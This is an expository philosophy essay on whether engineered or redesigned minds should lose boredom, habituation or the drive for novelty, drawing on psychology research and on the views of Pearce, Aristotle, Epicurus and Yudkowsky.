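# Removing Boredom from Redesigned Minds or Keeping the Drive for Novelty

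## What boredom does and how it could be changed

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged but not being engaged by what one is doing. People have complained of it for about two thousand years. *Same Same but Different* quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that the endless return of day and night, summer and autumn, sometimes made him feel seasick. So far, people have had little choice about whether they get bored, but drugs, genetic engineering or design from scratch might one day change that. Philosophers have asked whether redesigned minds should be able to get bored, and whether they should keep the taste for new things that usually goes with boredom.

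Suppose a cellist no longer ages, expects to live for many centuries, and likes playing one particular Bach suite more than anything else. Someone offers her a dial that will stop the suite from ever going stale, so that the hundred-thousandth performance will satisfy her as much as the first good one did. Whether she should turn it depends largely on what the dial does, because "going stale" covers several different changes in a mind, and a device that blocks one of them might not block the others.

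### Boredom and its neighbours

*The Unengaged Mind* defines boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity", and psychologists still use this definition. Both the wanting and the inability are necessary. Someone slumped on a sofa who wants nothing is apathetic, and Danckert and Elpidorou (2023) treat apathy as a separate condition in *In search of boredom*. Someone dozing in the sun has very little to occupy her mind but isn't bored, because she wants no more than she has. For this reason, Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* that relaxation falls just within the lower edge of satisfactory engagement.

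The drive for novelty is a persistent tendency to seek and prefer what one has not yet encountered or learned. It can operate without boredom, since a traveller who is enjoying Lisbon may already be planning a trip to Porto. A lack of novelty doesn't have to cause boredom either. Danckert and Elpidorou give regular family meals as an example of something meaningful that is not new, and they add that experimental art or a foreign language can be new but mean nothing to the person encountering it. Fok (2026) gives two similar examples in *Boredom*, an essay for the magazine Philosophy Now. Fok is hardly ever bored by crocheting, although it is very repetitive, whereas an imaginary holidaymaker looks forward to a trip for weeks and is bored after arriving.

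Curiosity is narrower than the drive for novelty. It is the wish for a particular piece of missing information, and it feels good. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for one dish. Boredom makes a person want to leave an unsatisfying situation, while curiosity draws them towards information they know they lack. They think a person can't be bored and curious at the same moment but can easily be prone to both. Across studies, the correlation between the two dispositions ranges from about −0.3 to +0.5, so how easily someone gets bored is a poor guide to how curious they are.

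Habituation is a simpler process than boredom and occurs in very simple animals. *Habituation to pain*, a review, gives Rankin and colleagues' 2009 definition, in which a behavioural response weakens because the stimulus repeats, not because the senses or muscles are tired. People stop noticing a ticking clock without being bored by it. If the stimulus stops for long enough, the response at least partly returns.

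Enjoyment also usually fades with repetition, as Galak and Redden (2018) describe in their review, *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*. The broader term is hedonic adaptation, which Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define as a reduction in the emotional intensity of circumstances, both good and bad. The pleasure of a pay rise, for instance, fades after a while. Here too, boredom need not follow. A person can eat chocolate until it gives no more pleasure, then stop and want nothing else in its place.

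### What boredom is for

Psychologists today usually explain boredom, unpleasant as it is, by its function, and they usually compare it to pain. Pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove. Boredom, according to In-Mind's *Bug or feature?*, an article for general readers, makes a person leave an activity that is not worth their while. It carries no information about what to do instead. *Why Boredom Is Interesting* draws the same comparison and names two triggers for boredom, a lack of attention and a lack of meaning.

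To explain how boredom works, Danckert and Elpidorou argue that people keep their mental engagement within a "Goldilocks" zone, neither too little nor too much. This involves three processes: having a desired level of engagement, monitoring the actual level, and comparing the two. When engagement falls outside the zone, people can feel bored, frustrated or anxious, and boredom prompts them to make a change. Whether an activity is engaging enough depends on the desired level. A detective novel on the beach is enough for someone who wants to relax, but someone who wants to finish a draft will need to engage with the world differently.

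They reach this model partly by criticizing simpler ones, including the theory that boredom is just a need for novelty. That theory explains why repetitive tasks are dull, but not why people can lose themselves in familiar tasks or why new situations that overload the mind are so often boring. Constantly seeking new things would also be self-defeating, because people would get used to novelty too.

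In *Boredom as Cognitive Allostasis*, a chapter of the book *The Anatomy of Boredom*, Elpidorou argues that boredom belongs to a system that works like a thermostat but regulates engagement instead of temperature. Both have something that sets the desired range, a sensor, a comparator that detects errors, and a mechanism that corrects them. But a person's range shifts with age, education, goals and experience, and people also learn to anticipate and avoid boredom. (Allostasis means stability through change.) Trudel and colleagues develop this idea to explain why some people are bored so much of the time. They suggest that experience may have set these people's range too high or too narrow for anything available to satisfy it.

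A task can fail to engage someone because it is monotonous and has too little in it, or because it is chaotic and has too much to make sense of. In both cases the mind takes in little that it can use. The same task can also go from too demanding to not demanding enough. *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* (Wolff, Özay-Otgonbayar and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined hour of naming the colours in which words appear on a screen. The first five minutes are a strain, the next five are absorbing, and by the fiftieth minute the chair is uncomfortable and the person's thoughts are drifting. The task is the same as it was at the start, but the person has become better at it and it now demands little of them.

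If all that matters to such a system is closing the gap between expected and actual engagement, it seems a creature could close it by expecting less, and then sit contentedly in a dark, silent room. Elpidorou replies that these expectations are desires. People want a certain amount of engagement and don't merely predict it, and a creature that wanted only what a dark room offers would not be bored there. Elpidorou concedes that this reply leaves the desires themselves unexplained. The chapter sketches a second answer, in which the system also tracks whether the gap is shrinking, so a room where nothing ever improves would soon become boring. Ordinary people cannot lower their expectations at will, but someone able to adjust their own mind directly perhaps could.

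Some philosophers doubt that boredom tracks engagement. Fok discusses Cheshire Calhoun's view that boredom is a wish to escape the pressure of "should". Calhoun's example is a graduate student who, bored with her dissertation, spends hours in inane chat groups. She would surely pick something better if she were looking for meaning, but she might pick chat groups if she were sick of obligations. The view also fits the examples of the holidaymaker, who is supposed to be having a good time, and crochet, which nobody is supposed to be doing. It has more trouble with creatures that don't judge what they should do. Elpidorou argues that theories based on meaning alone fail if animals or infants can be bored without registering meaning, and the same objection seems to apply to a theory based on "should". The engagement model can also explain the holiday example, since weeks of looking forward to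 a trip raise the level of engagement it has to reach.

### Four ways to set the dial

Suppose the dial removes only the bad feeling of boredom. The cellist begins the suite for the thousandth time, her attention slips, and she may well notice, without discomfort, that nothing in the piece is left for her to work out. It is harder to say whether she then stops playing. Elpidorou holds that the unpleasantness is what seizes attention and moves a person to act, and *The association between boredom and mind-wandering weakens with increasing depressive symptom severity* (2026) likewise attributes boredom's push towards new sources of information to the fact that it feels bad. Without the feeling, she may notice that the piece has nothing new for her and not be moved to do anything about it. She is still drawn to new things that interest her, though. If she wonders what a sonata by some forgotten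 composer is like, she will go and find out without first having to be miserable.

Seiler and Dan predict that people with this temperament, low in boredom and high in curiosity, will build up dense knowledge of a few subjects, while people with the opposite profile will know a little about a great many. This is a hypothesis for future studies, and it is about ordinary people, not redesigned ones. If it holds for the cellist, she will keep exploring, but mostly close to what she already knows.

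Removing habituation instead makes the opening bars strike her the thousandth time as they did the first, although she remembers hearing them the previous 999 times. Some people may already be partly like this. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* sorts people into those whose enjoyment drops quickly with repetition, those whose enjoyment declines steadily, and those whose enjoyment stays flat. She keeps her taste for novelty and can still prefer an unplayed piece to a played one. But because she never enjoys the old piece any less, she chooses a new one only for its own appeal, and will probably switch less often than she used to.

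She might also still get bored. If boredom reflects a lack of engagement, a piece she has completely mastered could still sound lovely to her but give her mind nothing to do.

Removing habituation entirely would be a disaster. She would never stop noticing the clock's ticking, for example. In *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*, Nicoletti, Bruzzone and colleagues (2025) built a minimal mathematical model of habituation and checked its dynamics against neural recordings from a zebrafish larva. They found that the information a system gains about its surroundings peaks at an intermediate level of habituation. This result concerns sensing far simpler than listening to Bach, but it is a reason to think that fading responses are useful. Adaptation to bad circumstances matters too. Frederick and Loewenstein include bereavement, disability and imprisonment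 among the cases they review, and a being whose feelings never faded would keep its griefs at full strength along with its pleasures. Anyone who wants this edit presumably wants a selective version that keeps enjoyment from fading and leaves other habituation intact.

If the dial removes the preference for novelty, the cellist can still tire of the suite. Around the thousandth performance it may bore her badly, and she will put it down. But unfamiliarity no longer makes a piece appealing to her, so she picks up another old favourite. Responses recover with rest, so if she rotated thirty pieces, each might be fresh again by its next turn, and she would never need a new one. She could live this way for centuries, often mildly bored but always able to relieve it, without ever exploring. She would try something new only if she had a practical reason, such as a broken string that ruled out her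 usual pieces, or if boredom, which makes her want a change but not any particular one, happened to lead her to something unfamiliar.

Combining edits prevents even those accidents. Elpidorou warns that an artificial agent that cannot be bored might get stuck in a loop, learning the same fact over and over. The cellist seems most at risk of this if she loses both boredom and the drive for novelty, since either one could still get her out of the loop.

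The last edit keeps boredom, including the bad feeling, but changes what triggers it. The change could go in almost any direction. A designer might widen the range of acceptable engagement to include the thousandth performance, so that the cellist plays with full attention and no wish to be elsewhere. Or the designer might make her bored only when she has stopped learning and something better is within reach, in which case she drops the suite sooner than an unedited player would. Trudel and colleagues offer a mild precedent when they ask whether treatment could reset the expectations of highly boredom-prone people. The reply to the dark-room problem makes retuning more than a technical adjustment, because if the expectations are desires, moving the range changes what she wants. Removing the bad feeling, by contrast, could leave her wanting more than the suite gives her without minding that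 she lacks it.

### What the dispute is about

Whether any of this would be good for her depends on what makes a life good. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and suffering determine how good a life is. A hedonist will favor a dial that keeps pleasure high, and will mainly ask whether the cellist is missing something still more pleasant. Others think that discovery, variety or growth has terminal value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. If novelty has only instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having only for what it brings about, then a being that already has everything novelty could bring has no further use for it. A related worry is wireheading, which means driving a reward or satisfaction signal directly, so that it no longer tracks what it was supposed to track. The term alludes to a wire run into the brain's reward system, and critics suspect that the dial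 does essentially the same thing.

Those who favour removing boredom hold that a being at a stable optimum, the best condition it can reach and keep without further change, loses nothing by staying there, and that boredom would only spoil it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human values, argues that minds without the drive for novelty could fill the future with one endlessly repeated experience and so lose most of what would have made that future worth having. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought of boredom as something close to a perception, which an immortal would rightly have after running out of categorical desires, the desires that give a person a reason to go on living. David Pearce, who campaigns for the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, proposes "gradients of bliss", in which a mind always feels good but to varying degrees, so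 that its feelings still carry information. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about life after technology has solved most practical problems, distinguishes how interested someone feels from the interestingness of their life, or how interesting it really is, so altering a mind to guarantee the feeling may not make its life more interesting.

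## The case for removing boredom

People often object that a future of lasting happiness would be dull. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) lists this as the eighth objection to its plan to replace suffering with gradients of bliss, in the words of someone who expects to get bored of being happy all the time. Pearce's reply, which he added some time after 1995, is a short biological case for getting rid of boredom altogether.

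He says engineered happiness would not be tedious, because the engineers would have removed whatever in the brain produces tedium. He also suspects a failure of imagination, since people can invent endless disasters but struggle to picture varied happy lives. He thinks there are potentially as many ways to be happy as to be wretched, and he predicts that within a few generations nobody will be physically able to feel bored.

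So far this shows only that the inhabitants of such a world would not complain, and whether they would have reason to depends on the rest of the argument.

### An accident of evolution

According to Pearce, boredom arose by chance, like every other state of mind, and natural selection kept it because getting bored in the right circumstances helped animals pass on their genes. A trait that helps genes spread can still be bad for the animal that carries them. He thinks sadness, anxiety and discontent all fit this pattern, and that the brain's feedback mechanisms would leave most people periodically bored even in perfect surroundings.

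An evolutionary origin doesn't show that boredom is worthless, since curiosity, affection and pleasure evolved too. But being natural isn't enough reason to keep it, because famine and infanticide are also natural, as Pearce points out in answer to another objection. A defender of boredom therefore has to say what it does for people now, and the usual answer is that it gets them out of activities that aren't worth their while. Pearce thinks something less unpleasant could do that kind of job. Simple robots already learn to avoid harmful stimuli, presumably without suffering, and he expects that engineers could give living things an equally painless way to protect themselves.

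Pearce traces boredom to the negative feedback by which the brain builds up tolerance. Some of this feedback is fast, as in short-term habituation. Some is slower and works through genes that adjust a nerve cell's receptors, so that the same chemical signal comes to have less effect. He thinks engineers could disable and replace both kinds. As a precedent for lasting good moods, he describes patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s who took iproniazid, a drug that blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and related chemicals. After a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed before, and by his account the effect did not wear off while they kept taking the drug.

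Pearce proposes to remove habituation, so an objection in *The Other Side of Happiness*, an article critical of his project, may apply only to people as they are. The article argues that endless pleasure is unlikely to be idyllic because habituation dulls both pleasures, such as a massage, and pains, such as icy sea water. Some pleasures also last fairly well without engineering. *Touch Satiety* reports that stroking people's skin for 50 minutes only slightly reduced how pleasant it felt. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review, finds little evidence that drug users usually come to like the drug less, although clinicians widely believe that users develop tolerance to euphoria. Another review, *Heroin and its metabolites*, describes rats that stimulated their own brains more readily on morphine and showed no tolerance to this effect after several weeks of intermittent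 and increasing doses.

This evidence supports Pearce's case about pleasure more than his case about boredom. On the engagement model, the cellist could lose all her habituation to the suite and still be bored by it. To make boredom impossible, engineers would also have to alter whatever sets the level of engagement she wants or makes falling short of it unpleasant. Pearce could easily accept this, since that system is also in the brain, but he would then be proposing a different edit.

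### Does happiness pall?

Pearce's boldest empirical claim is that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres confirms that "happiness, and happiness itself alone, never palls". He has in mind experiments that began in the 1950s, when the psychologist James Olds put electrodes into rats' brains. Olds deprived a rat of food for 24 hours, then placed it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat learned to go halfway down the right arm, where it received the current, and it never went on to the food. According to a figure caption from the textbook publisher Macmillan, some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for stimulation for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

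Pearce says that such a rat seems incapable of getting bored with its happiness. The rat certainly goes on wanting the current, but it may not be happy. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing, and that their own experiments on food reward in rats changed their minds. According to *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015), a large, widely distributed brain system generates wanting, and a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots" generates pleasure.

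Human cases are harder to interpret than this division suggests. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients buttons with which they could stimulate their own brains. One of them, known as B-19, did so about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* quotes Heath's report that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. But according to BBC's *The science of addiction*, Heath expected B-19 to call the sensation fantastic or wonderful, and B-19 did not seem to enjoy it at all. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, which draws on a closer reading of the transcripts, concludes that electrodes of this kind mostly produced wanting, sometimes with an unpleasant nervousness, and produced liking in only a few cases.

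The experiments show that wanting can persist for hours or a day, which is much less than Pearce needs, but they don't show that he is wrong. *Utopian Neuroscience*, a talk published by BLTC, the organisation Pearce founded, locates the "ultimate" hotspots in two small patches of the rat brain, one of them a cubic millimetre in size. If engineers could activate those directly, the pleasure might last, and counting how often a rat presses a lever can't settle whether it would.

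Pearce has better evidence in people who are happy by temperament. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports his argument that some people are depressed all their lives, so constant happiness should be possible too. In an interview that Pearce and Joy (2025) published as *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, he names Jo Cameron as someone whose ordinary mood is unusually high, and recommends that scientists study such people for hidden drawbacks. If these people stay happy for decades, happiness does not need misery as a contrast. But a cheerful person can still find a meeting dull, so a lasting good mood doesn't show that boredom has gone, and certainly not that one activity could please someone forever.

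Pearce seems to partly concede this last point, since the happy people he describes apparently still move on from things. He says that outside the laboratory, positive emotion attaches to one object after another, and some of those objects may eventually stop being satisfying.

### Newness as a feeling

Pearce argues that newness is itself a feeling, so a life of lasting happiness need not go stale. In déjà vu, a new situation seems familiar, and in the rarer jamais vu, something well known seems strange. The sense of familiarity or novelty can therefore differ from what a person has actually encountered. Pearce also holds that the mind is identical with the brain, and he sees no biological reason why every second of life could not carry the thrill of witnessing the world's creation.

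Whether something feels new can differ from whether it is new. Between 60 and 80 per cent of people have had déjà vu at some time, according to *Entropy, Amnesia, and Abnormal Déjà Experiences*. In *The awareness of novelty for strangely familiar words*, researchers tried to produce something like it in the laboratory, using words that felt familiar although the participants knew they were new, and 18 of 30 people reported déjà vu at least once. The opposite happens when someone repeats a common word aloud until it sounds like meaningless noise, which *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation* describes as a temporary loss of the word's meaning. This is a discouraging model for the cellist, because the person repeating the word loses their grasp of something they understood and gains no new insight into it.

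Déjà vu can also be disconcerting or even distressing when it lasts for minutes, hours or days. If the suite always felt new to the cellist, she would either remember playing it 999 times and live with a feeling that contradicted her memory, or have to lose the memory.

Pearce could say that he wants only the delight that often comes with new things, without the impression that they are new. A person can be thrilled by a view she has known since childhood without thinking it is new. But then déjà vu and jamais vu do little for his argument, because they concern recognition, not delight. He needs cases where the thrill doesn't depend on novelty, and euphoric mania is one. People in that state find that everything is "supercharged with significance", as he puts it in *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a discussion on an online philosophy forum. He immediately adds that transhumanists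 don't advocate a world of mania. *Utopian Neuroscience* explains that this is because people in mania lose their critical judgement.

In a smaller example from the same talk, stimulating a region of the left temporal lobe makes everything seem hilarious. A person who laughs at both a good joke and a coat-stand can't use her laughter to tell which is funny. A feeling of revelation that came every second, whatever was happening, would be just as uninformative. Pearce recognises this, and says the sense of beauty in future minds almost certainly won't be an undiscriminating "wow". He wants the feeling to vary with its object but never drop below a very high level. That is a more sensible proposal than the last lines of his reply to the eighth objection, and some performances of the suite would still thrill the cellist less than others.

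Suppose the engineers succeed, and the cellist feels the thrill of discovery at the right moments and in the right degree, with her judgement intact, but discovers nothing. Whether she has lost anything depends on how novelty matters. *Utopian Neuroscience* distinguishes two cases. A mathematician wants her theorem to be true, not just to have the experience of proving it. A sculptor who makes something beautiful needs only the response of the people who look at it, because on Pearce's view beauty lies wholly in that response. The cellist lacks nothing if novelty matters in the way beauty does for him, but if it matters in the way a proof does, she has only the feeling of a discovery she hasn't made. The example of déjà vu doesn't show which comparison is right, and it may even help the critic, since it shows that such feelings can be mistaken.

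### Why a hedonist would remove it

Pearce concludes that nothing is lost if the feeling can be had without the novelty. This conclusion rests on his view of value. In the note that opens the manifesto, he describes value as a distinctive "mode of experience" that biology can maximise. Thirty years later he told Joy that the scale from pain to pleasure is the world's built-in measure of good and bad. On that view, novelty matters only as a way of producing good experiences, so someone who can produce them without it loses nothing of value by giving it up.

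Suppose the suite gives the cellist ten units of pleasure when it is fresh, and the next best piece gives her six. As she repeats the suite, she enjoys it less, until she does better to play something else, so her average falls below ten. If the suite never fades, she gets ten every time and also avoids the unpleasantness of boredom. A hedonist cannot object that she now ignores the other pieces, because they would give her no more than six.

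The sum changes if an unplayed sonata would give her fifteen units. A mind that no longer looks for new music then loses five units at every performance and never notices. Hedonism therefore gives a straightforward reason to remove the bad feeling of boredom and to stop pleasures fading, but it supports removing the preference for novelty only once a being has reached its best state. Pearce doesn't think anyone is near that state, and he expects pleasures billions of times richer than today's. *Utopian Neuroscience* concedes that lifelong contemplative calm might leave a blissful civilisation stuck in a rut. It grants that one could reply "so what?", but suggests promoting a more restless well-being, high in dopamine, novelty-seeking and curiosity, while warning that this has its own pitfalls. On Berridge's findings, one pitfall could be a mind that wants more and more without enjoying it.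 Still, Pearce, the most prominent opponent of boredom, would keep the drive for novelty, at least for the medium term.

Pearce's ethics is narrower than ordinary hedonism. He is a negative utilitarian, meaning he thinks that preventing suffering is what matters ethically and that happiness counts only to break ties. In the interview he lists boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret as things to eliminate. His ethics gives him a direct reason to remove the unpleasantness of boredom, however useful it has been, provided that removing it doesn't cause worse suffering elsewhere. It gives him no reason to change habituation or the taste for new things except where they lead to suffering.

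Bramble (2016) argues in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that nothing benefits a person except by affecting her experience. If success or fame could benefit people without changing what their experiences are like, he reasons, it could benefit them after they died. But Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became enormously famous after death, and their lives were no less unfortunate for it. If Bramble is right, the cellist who has the exact experience of discovery has missed nothing that a real discovery would have given her.

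Bramble admits that many philosophers don't share his intuition about the dead. His argument also has a gap when applied to discovery. A person can become famous after death but must be alive to discover something, so the value of discovery could end at death whether or not it depends on how discovery feels.

Hedonists disagree about whether repetition is harmless. Bramble argues that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing new in how pleasure feels, add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes, though they can be useful, as a morning coffee is. On his view, the cellist's hundred-thousandth identical performance is worth nothing to her in itself, however much she enjoys it.

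### A god's pleasure and a limit to pleasure

The view that needing change is a defect is much older than neuroscience, and it doesn't require hedonism. At the end of Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that no single thing is always pleasant to us because human nature isn't simple. Each person has more than one element, and what one element does goes against the nature of the other. If a being had a simple nature, the same activity would always please it most, which is why Aristotle's god enjoys a single, simple pleasure for ever. Aristotle cites a poet's line that change in all things is sweet, but he attributes the sweetness to a defect and says that a nature which needs change is neither simple nor good.

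On this account, someone who took away the cellist's need for variety would be repairing her. That idea appeals to supporters of removing boredom, but it comes with a condition that Pearce's argument lacks, because Aristotle says earlier in the same book that pleasure is the unimpeded activity of a being in its natural state. His god is always active, though its activity never changes. A cellist who plays superbly and never tires of it is somewhat like this god, and much more so than a rat with an electrode. The repair would also take more than adjusting receptors, because Aristotle attributes the need for variety to a conflict between parts of our nature, not to a response wearing out. Ending that conflict would mean making the cellist a much simpler kind of being, and it isn't clear how much of her would be left.

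Epicurus reaches a similar conclusion in *Principal Doctrines* by arguing that pleasure has a limit. Pleasure is greatest when all pain has gone, and after that bodily pleasure can vary but not increase. Someone at this limit who eats the same bread every day has as much pleasure as someone who eats a new dish each night, and so gives up nothing that this kind of hedonist would count. Boredom is a pain, so a bored person hasn't reached the limit and has good reason to get rid of the boredom.

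Yet Epicurus only partly supports those who want to enjoy a best state for centuries, because he also holds that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time, if we measure pleasure's limits by reason. In his view, a mind that grasps this already has a complete life and doesn't need an endless one. He expected people to reach this understanding by thinking clearly and dropping desires that are hard to satisfy, without changing their biology. Pearce rejects the idea that pleasure has an upper limit. Asked about the future, he wonders who would choose to be a hedonic billionaire when they could be a trillionaire. He therefore can't use Epicurus's reason for thinking that variety adds nothing, because he thinks something better may always lie ahead.

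### When discovery stops paying

*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that boredom has been valuable but could stop being so. Boredom helped our ancestors and is still useful, partly because it drives scientific progress, which has improved people's lives enough to justify the discontent. But in a far future where people have almost complete control over their surroundings, further technology might bring too little benefit to justify keeping them below perfect happiness. The post suggests that people could then edit boredom out, or directly control when and how they feel it.

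The argument is that we should keep boredom as long as the discoveries it prompts are worth more than the misery it causes, and remove it once they are worth less, with no prospect of recovery. This avoids the weakness in Pearce's appeal to evolution because it doesn't rely on where boredom came from. The post argues that the proposal shouldn't alarm us because people already manage their emotions, for instance by leaving communities that keep them angry. Some may also fear that full control would take away the unpredictability that makes life exciting, and the post replies that we could change our need for unpredictability too.

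That second reply can be made to every objection of its kind, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. If each thing people would miss can be met by an offer to stop them missing it, the argument would justify removing anything at all. The post comes close to this conclusion. It imagines giving every child the best possible genes and upbringing, and concludes that everyone would end up the same. The writer admits to some horror at this but suggests that people from the past would be horrified by the present too. Several commenters answered that people value diversity for its own sake, or that a population of identical people would be vulnerable to a new disease. The defence was that people mostly value diversity for what it brings, and that a sufficiently advanced society, perhaps looked after by artificial general intelligence, would not have to worry about such threats.

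The calculation weighs the discontent of boredom against the discoveries boredom brings. Curiosity also brings discoveries, and according to Seiler and Dan it feels good, so it causes no comparable discontent. If curiosity could keep research going on its own, people could remove boredom long before discoveries stopped being worthwhile. On this argument, they would have no reason to remove the drive for novelty, then or later, unless it made them discontented.

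One commenter doubted that the day would ever come, since mathematics supplies endless problems. The post's defender wondered whether these would be any more exciting than working out another digit of pi. The commenter replied that a fixed procedure will give any digit of pi, but no single procedure gives all the "busy beaver" numbers, which measure how long the simplest programs can run before they stop, so finding more of them takes new mathematics. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there will be nothing left to learn. But the post's argument depends only on the weaker claim that what remains to be learned will do little to improve anyone's life, which could be true even if hard problems never run out. That claim will not persuade people who love the problems for themselves, such as the commenter, who counted creativity as a terminal value. A separate post, *Against Against Boredom*,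 set out a moral theory on which eliminating boredom is objectionable.

The defender then asked what the commenter would do if the exciting truths ran out and there were a way to feel the same thrill directly. This case is harder than the cellist's because she could have found a new sonata, whereas here nothing is left to find, so accepting the thrill would not mean passing up a discovery. The commenter still refused, and would rather have died. Pressed for a reason, the commenter compared the offer to a drug that makes people happy forever and cuts them off from reality.

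## The case that removing the drive would destroy most value

Yudkowsky would refuse the thrill too, but he thinks much more is at stake than one person's hold on reality. In his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, he tries to list the human qualities so important that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness, though he calls the attempt a fool's errand because human nature is complicated and nobody knows how the rest of it would change if a single emotion disappeared. He also thinks humans might want to be friends with aliens that had independently evolved just these few qualities.

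Boredom looks more out of place on the list than sympathy or consciousness, partly because Yudkowsky means the drive for novelty, not the unpleasant feeling. *Value is Fragile*, which he posted eleven days later, describes boredom as our desire not to do the same thing over and over again. His argument doesn't require the cellist to suffer. She could lose the bad feeling of boredom and keep what he cares about, as long as she still wanted new music.

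### What counts as new

Yudkowsky accepts some repetition. People breathe the same way for decades, and he sees no reason why they should tire of it. But he objects to playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, which he thinks would still be repetitive even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

To explain the difference, Yudkowsky sorts what minds do into three levels. The bottom level includes breathing, cell division and, for a mind that runs on a computer, the switching of transistors. These processes allow so few variations that nobody could avoid repeating them, and everything more interesting depends on them. The top level includes thinking, learning from evidence and caring about sentient minds. These activities stay the same too, but someone who never stops thinking still has an immense number of things to think about, and the activities are connected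 to who she is and what she values. He wants novelty at the level in between, which is what he means by mid-level novelty.

As a first approximation, Yudkowsky says that something is novel if it contains something learnable that earlier insights don't cover. The recoloured game fails this test because the player already knows how to beat the level and the new colours teach her nothing about it. The cellist would gain little from playing the suite on a cello with a different varnish, but working out a new way to phrase the sarabande would count as novel. Her thousandth performance could even contain more novelty than her tenth, if she had only just begun to understand the piece by then. His worry applies to the hundred-thousandth, when she has nothing left to work out.

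He gives two examples of what would go wrong if people got bored at the top level. A scientist who is discovering the true laws of physics suddenly gets sick of changing her beliefs to fit her observations, the one constant that made all her discoveries possible, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan. A conscious version of the chess computer Deep Blue enjoys its games because each brings new opponents and positions. Then it becomes able to watch its own program run, and the games all look the same to it, though they are as varied as before, because in every one it sees itself evaluate a position, sort the possible moves, extend the best one and start again.

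Yudkowsky admits to a small, unreasonable fear that he would feel this way if he ever fully understood how intelligence works. He doesn't expect to, because knowing roughly what a brain does is different from watching it work. He also says that a mind that could edit itself could reasonably exempt some levels of self-observation from boredom. So the best-known defender of boredom accepts one of the four edits, retuning what triggers it. His three levels describe how he thinks boredom should work in the long run. He doubts that human boredom works that way now, and guesses that it responds to cruder things such as predictability, surprise and effort.

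### How a means became an end

Yudkowsky and Pearce give similar accounts of how boredom evolved. Natural selection favoured animals that explored as well as exploiting what they had already found, so they evolved a distaste for repetition. Pearce concludes that we have no obligation to keep boredom. Yudkowsky points out that selection gave animals the desire without the reason for it, so the desire persists when the reason no longer applies. People enjoy sex when they are using contraception, although sex evolved because it produces offspring. In the same way, he says, we now explore for the sake of exploring, and a steady trickle of mid-level novelty is a terminal value for us.

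This history doesn't show that novelty is a terminal value, though. Evolution gave people a taste for many things, such as sugar, but they don't believe that a future with less of them would be much worse. Yudkowsky's argument depends on us endorsing the desire for novelty when we think about it, and he uses examples to try to show that we do.

His account also implies that other minds might lack the desire altogether, since he argues that an ideal agent could explore efficiently without it. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of *Value is Fragile*, one contributor gives an evolved alien species a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of sharing our wish for a steady trickle of novelty, and a low chance of having a sense of humour. Another contributor complained that these guesses came with hardly any argument. If they are roughly right,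 though, we can't assume that the drive would reappear by itself in minds designed without it.

### One experience for ever

The central example in *Value is Fragile* is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the desire not to repeat itself. It replays a single highly optimised experience for the rest of time, across all the space it can reach.

Suppose a mind without boredom ranks every experience it could have by the love, beauty, humour and pleasure in it, and chooses the one that comes out on top. A human would then mark that experience down for having just happened, but this mind has no reason to, so it chooses the same experience again. The same reasoning kept the cellist playing the suite, and this mind applies it to everything it values and to all the time and matter it controls. Nobody in the resulting future suffers or complains, but Yudkowsky thinks that future contains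 almost nothing of worth.

He describes two other futures that each lack one thing. In one, a mind has the feelings people most enjoy, such as the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He concludes that value can shatter at "a single blow", but adds that not every loss would have this effect. The loss would be permanent, since nothing would be left that wanted the missing value back.

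The first mind probably lacks more than one value. If it still wanted to make real discoveries, it would have a reason to move on even without caring about novelty as such, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. Wanting to watch a friend change over the years would have a similar effect. To keep the mind in its loop, Yudkowsky has to remove every value that only something new can satisfy. His definition of novelty removes many of these values because it ties novelty to learning, so a mind with no preference for novelty also has no wish to learn for its own sake. But this means that removing the preference takes away more than a single value. An engineer who removed only the cellist's preference for unfamiliar music, and left her other curiosity intact, would do far less damage.

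Yudkowsky doesn't think that more novelty is always better. In *In Praise of Boredom* he imagines aliens for whom a slightly different shade of pixel makes a game new. They would never feel that they were repeating themselves, but most of their civilisation would seem repetitive to us. Other aliens might get bored much more easily than we do. They might look at one day in one human life and have no interest in seeing the rest of humanity. We would find them needlessly chaotic, because they would never play a game long enough to get good at it. He thinks humans would enjoy visiting a civilisation only if its sense of what counts as the same were close to ours.

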